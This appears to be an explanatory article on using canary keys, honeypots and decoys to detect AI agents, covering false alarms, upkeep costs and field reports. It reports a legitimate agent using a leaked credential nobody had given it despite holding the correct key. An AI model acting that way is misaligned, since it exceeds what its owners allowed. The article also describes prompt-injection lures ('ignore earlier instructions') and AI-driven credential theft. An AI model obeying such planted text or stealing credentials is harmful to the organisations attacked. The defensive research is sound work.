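| The same larger model, limit of 40 calls | Saw the canary key and left it alone, but never completed the export |

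In the second contest, the agent's instructions already contained the correct key. The agent still opened the debug page and tried to use the key that seemed to have leaked there instead of the correct one, and the gateway treated it like any other intruder.

Decoys work as alarms because legitimate users are supposed to have no reason to touch them. Starks quotes CISA's definition of a honeytoken, under which any interaction "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity". Employees with a working key would rarely look for another, and would probably wonder whether using one they found was allowed. A language model doing routine work behaves much like one running an attack, reading whatever might be relevant and trying what looks useful.

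Even rare mistakes add up when a company runs many agents. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions a month, one in a thousand uses a canary by mistake, and one intruder a month also uses one. Ten of the 11 monthly alerts will then be about the company's own agents. The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and Ghifiardi's three contests with models are far too few to estimate the real rate.

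Security teams already struggle with alerts about AI. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that these alerts rose by 685 percent between February and June, and that 94.1 percent were noise. The figures cover many kinds of alert and don't measure how often legitimate agents touch canaries, but they suggest that a new source of false alarms would add work for people who are already busy.

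A defender can still respond automatically to a doubtful alert if a mistake costs little. Let *P* be the probability that an alert comes from an intruder, *H* the harm that a block would prevent and *M* the cost of blocking a legitimate user. Blocking is worthwhile when

*PH* > (1 − *P*)*M*

If one alert in 11 is real, *H* must be more than ten times *M*. If the response disables an account that a hundred programs share, *M* could be a day's lost business. If it pauses one agent for 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's gateway did, *M* may be a few dollars, and even a modest chance of stopping a data theft justifies the pause. Narrow, reversible responses therefore suit networks where AI agents do ordinary work.

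A person or another program needs to check during the 15-minute pause whether the client was doing assigned work. Otherwise, an attacker can wait for the pause to end.

When the company's own agent touches bait, the alert is not always a false alarm. The agent in Ghifiardi's test used a credential that nobody had given it, which its owner would probably want to know. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, suggests using decoys to spot AI agents that employees run without permission, or approved ones that exceed their limits. A company that wants fewer of these alerts could block its agents from the places where it plants bait. Instructions alone may not be enough, since Ghifiardi's agent had the right key in its instructions and still used the wrong one.

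### Decoys that open a real way in

CISA warns that attackers must not be able to use a decoy to reach real systems or privileges. A canary key may have to belong to a real account with no permissions so that the system can record a login attempt. If an administrator later grants new permissions to every account in the same group and overlooks the canary account, an intruder who finds the key can use those permissions.

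A honeypot is riskier because the attacker can run commands on it or attack its software. *SC-26 Decoys*, a control from the US government's catalogue of security measures, calls for isolation so that malicious code from a decoy can't infect other systems. Open Security Architecture's copy of the control adds that some uses may require legal advice. CISA also recommends waiting to study live intruders until an organisation has thorough logging, isolated equipment and staff who can manage the legal and operational risks.

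During the fourth study, Ghifiardi found that a specially formed web address could make the monitoring server in his laboratory pass requests to other internal machines. The settings meant to keep the server off the internet were also unreliable. He fixed both faults, and neither affected the gateway. But the server was there only to watch the decoys, and a company that adds one like it also has to secure it.

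### Keeping it believable

A decoy becomes easier to spot over time, even if nobody touches it. If the utility changes its real keys every three months but leaves a canary key alone for two years, the canary's date shows that it is fake. A fake account for an employee who has left, or a decoy server named under an old scheme, has the same problem. Renewing decoys on the same schedule as the things they imitate prevents this.

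A canary also needs replacing after an intruder has used it, since the intruder may share what it learned with other agents. Whoever replaces it should also update the private record, because a forgotten false file can mislead a new employee years later, when everyone who knew about it has left.

CISA recommends continual testing through simulated attacks. The simplest test is to use the canary key and check whether an alert reaches the person who should act on it. Staff need no knowledge of AI to run this test, and it catches alerting failures that better bait would not fix.

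Maintaining decoys takes time in proportion to their number. If each one needs ten minutes of attention four times a year, 200 decoys take about 133 hours a year and one takes 40 minutes. Placing false credentials widely makes an agent more likely to read one, but for a small team the upkeep could cost more than the decoys themselves.

### Will it become standard practice?

Zeltser, a security executive who describes himself as a fan of deception, doubts that it will. He has seen interest rise and fall several times, and has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require deception. He thinks the deciding factor is how much attention defenders can spare, and AI has given them many problems that seem more urgent.

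The history he gives supports him. In 2018 Josh Zelonis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said companies were lukewarm about deception because it was "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". In 2019 Augusto Barros of Gartner, another research firm, advised buyers to check vendors' claims about how many working hours upkeep would take. In 2021 and 2022, larger companies bought or agreed to buy four of one commentator's top five deception vendors. Some of the technology survived as a feature of other products.

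Zeltser also sees reasons this time could be different. AI is finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and a decoy can reveal an intruder who came in through an unpatched flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials and saw "a compelling case" for wider use. Investors put $20 million into Tracebit in March 2026.

The strongest claims come from people who sell the technology. Snehal Antani, the head of Horizon3, told reporters that well-placed deception with a fast response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete" (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). Antani added that a capable attacker may recognise the deception and that organisations need other controls too. This caveat deserves more weight than the claim because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of ten runs against all of Tracebit's techniques, although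 nobody responded to alerts in that test.

The better reply to Zeltser is that a useful deployment can be very small. Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* suggests starting with one canary, in one place, with an alert the team knows how to handle. Tracebit sells canaries, but CISA similarly says that organisations can make their own and monitor them with free software or tools they already own. Zeltser's own advice is close to this, since he would add decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, such as work on identity, stored secrets or AI agents.

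This answers the objection about cost for a handful of canaries that detect intruders, but much less so for elaborate false environments meant to waste an agent's time, because those need planning, isolation and regular repair. If deception does spread, simple canaries will probably spread first.

### Observations outside laboratories

In 2024, Reworr and Volkov began the first systematic search for AI attackers in the wild, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They used a modified version of Cowrie to set up servers that looked poorly protected, and made them easy to find through search engines for internet-connected machines. When attackers logged in, the servers' replies contained prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a question that a simple script couldn't answer. A correct answer suggested a language model or a person, and a very quick correct answer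 suggested a model.

In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public tally, later reached 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed by both tests, or about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. The last month shown is December 2025, before the attacks with ARTEX. The count is probably also too low, because an agent that ignored the injected text would look like a script.

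By 2026 agents were much easier to find. On 10 May the security company Sysdig recorded its first intrusion driven by an AI agent, which Clark (2026) describes in *AI agent at the wheel*. The attacker broke into a server running marimo, a programming notebook, and collected cloud credentials. It used these to obtain a login key for a second machine, from which it copied an internal database. The attack took about 69 minutes by Sysdig's timeline.

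Clark reports no delay from decoys, but the agent tried credentials so quickly that it would very likely have set off a canary planted among them. It opened a file of saved database passwords and used one to log in 13 seconds later. It also picked a secret from a list and asked for it within about 20 seconds.

The agent also cut many of its results to between 10 and 40 lines, which Clark explains as a way to keep its context window clear. This habit would have protected it against time-wasting files, since a false file thousands of lines long would have used almost none of its resources.

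Sysdig later planted an instruction on a vulnerable marimo server, telling any language model that read a certain file to repeat a hidden marker. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that every AI-driven operator Sysdig profiled there repeated the marker, while a human attacker who opened the file twice did not. The planted text exposed attackers' agents in the field, but it relied on prompt injection, and Sysdig did not measure whether it cost the attackers time. The perfect detection rate may also be too high, because Sysdig treats not repeating the marker as a sign of a human and could mistake an agent that ignored the instruction for a person.

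Canaries have also exposed real breaches. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Dragos that put canaries in two million prompts sent to AI services and discovered breaches at three providers. This is good evidence that canaries can detect breaches, whoever the intruders were.

The ARTEX cases show that defenders can often detect current agents without any decoy. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, report that ordinary monitoring rules caught much of the activity. The agents also labelled their own work, with names such as "pentest-recon". Attackers can easily remove such labels, and a canary alert would not depend on them. For now, though, a company with good monitoring may gain less from canaries than laboratory tests suggest, because those tests rarely compare canaries with other alarms.

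None of these field reports measures how much time or money attackers lost to false data. The US Army wants to lure AI-assisted attackers into spending "down their tokens" on less important parts of its networks, according to Zeltser, but this is still a plan. Defenders rarely see an attacker's bill or its agents' notes. In one case, though, Wiz obtained the operator's leaked logs and could follow the attack from both sides. If a future leak covers a network with decoys, researchers could count the calls the agents spent on them.
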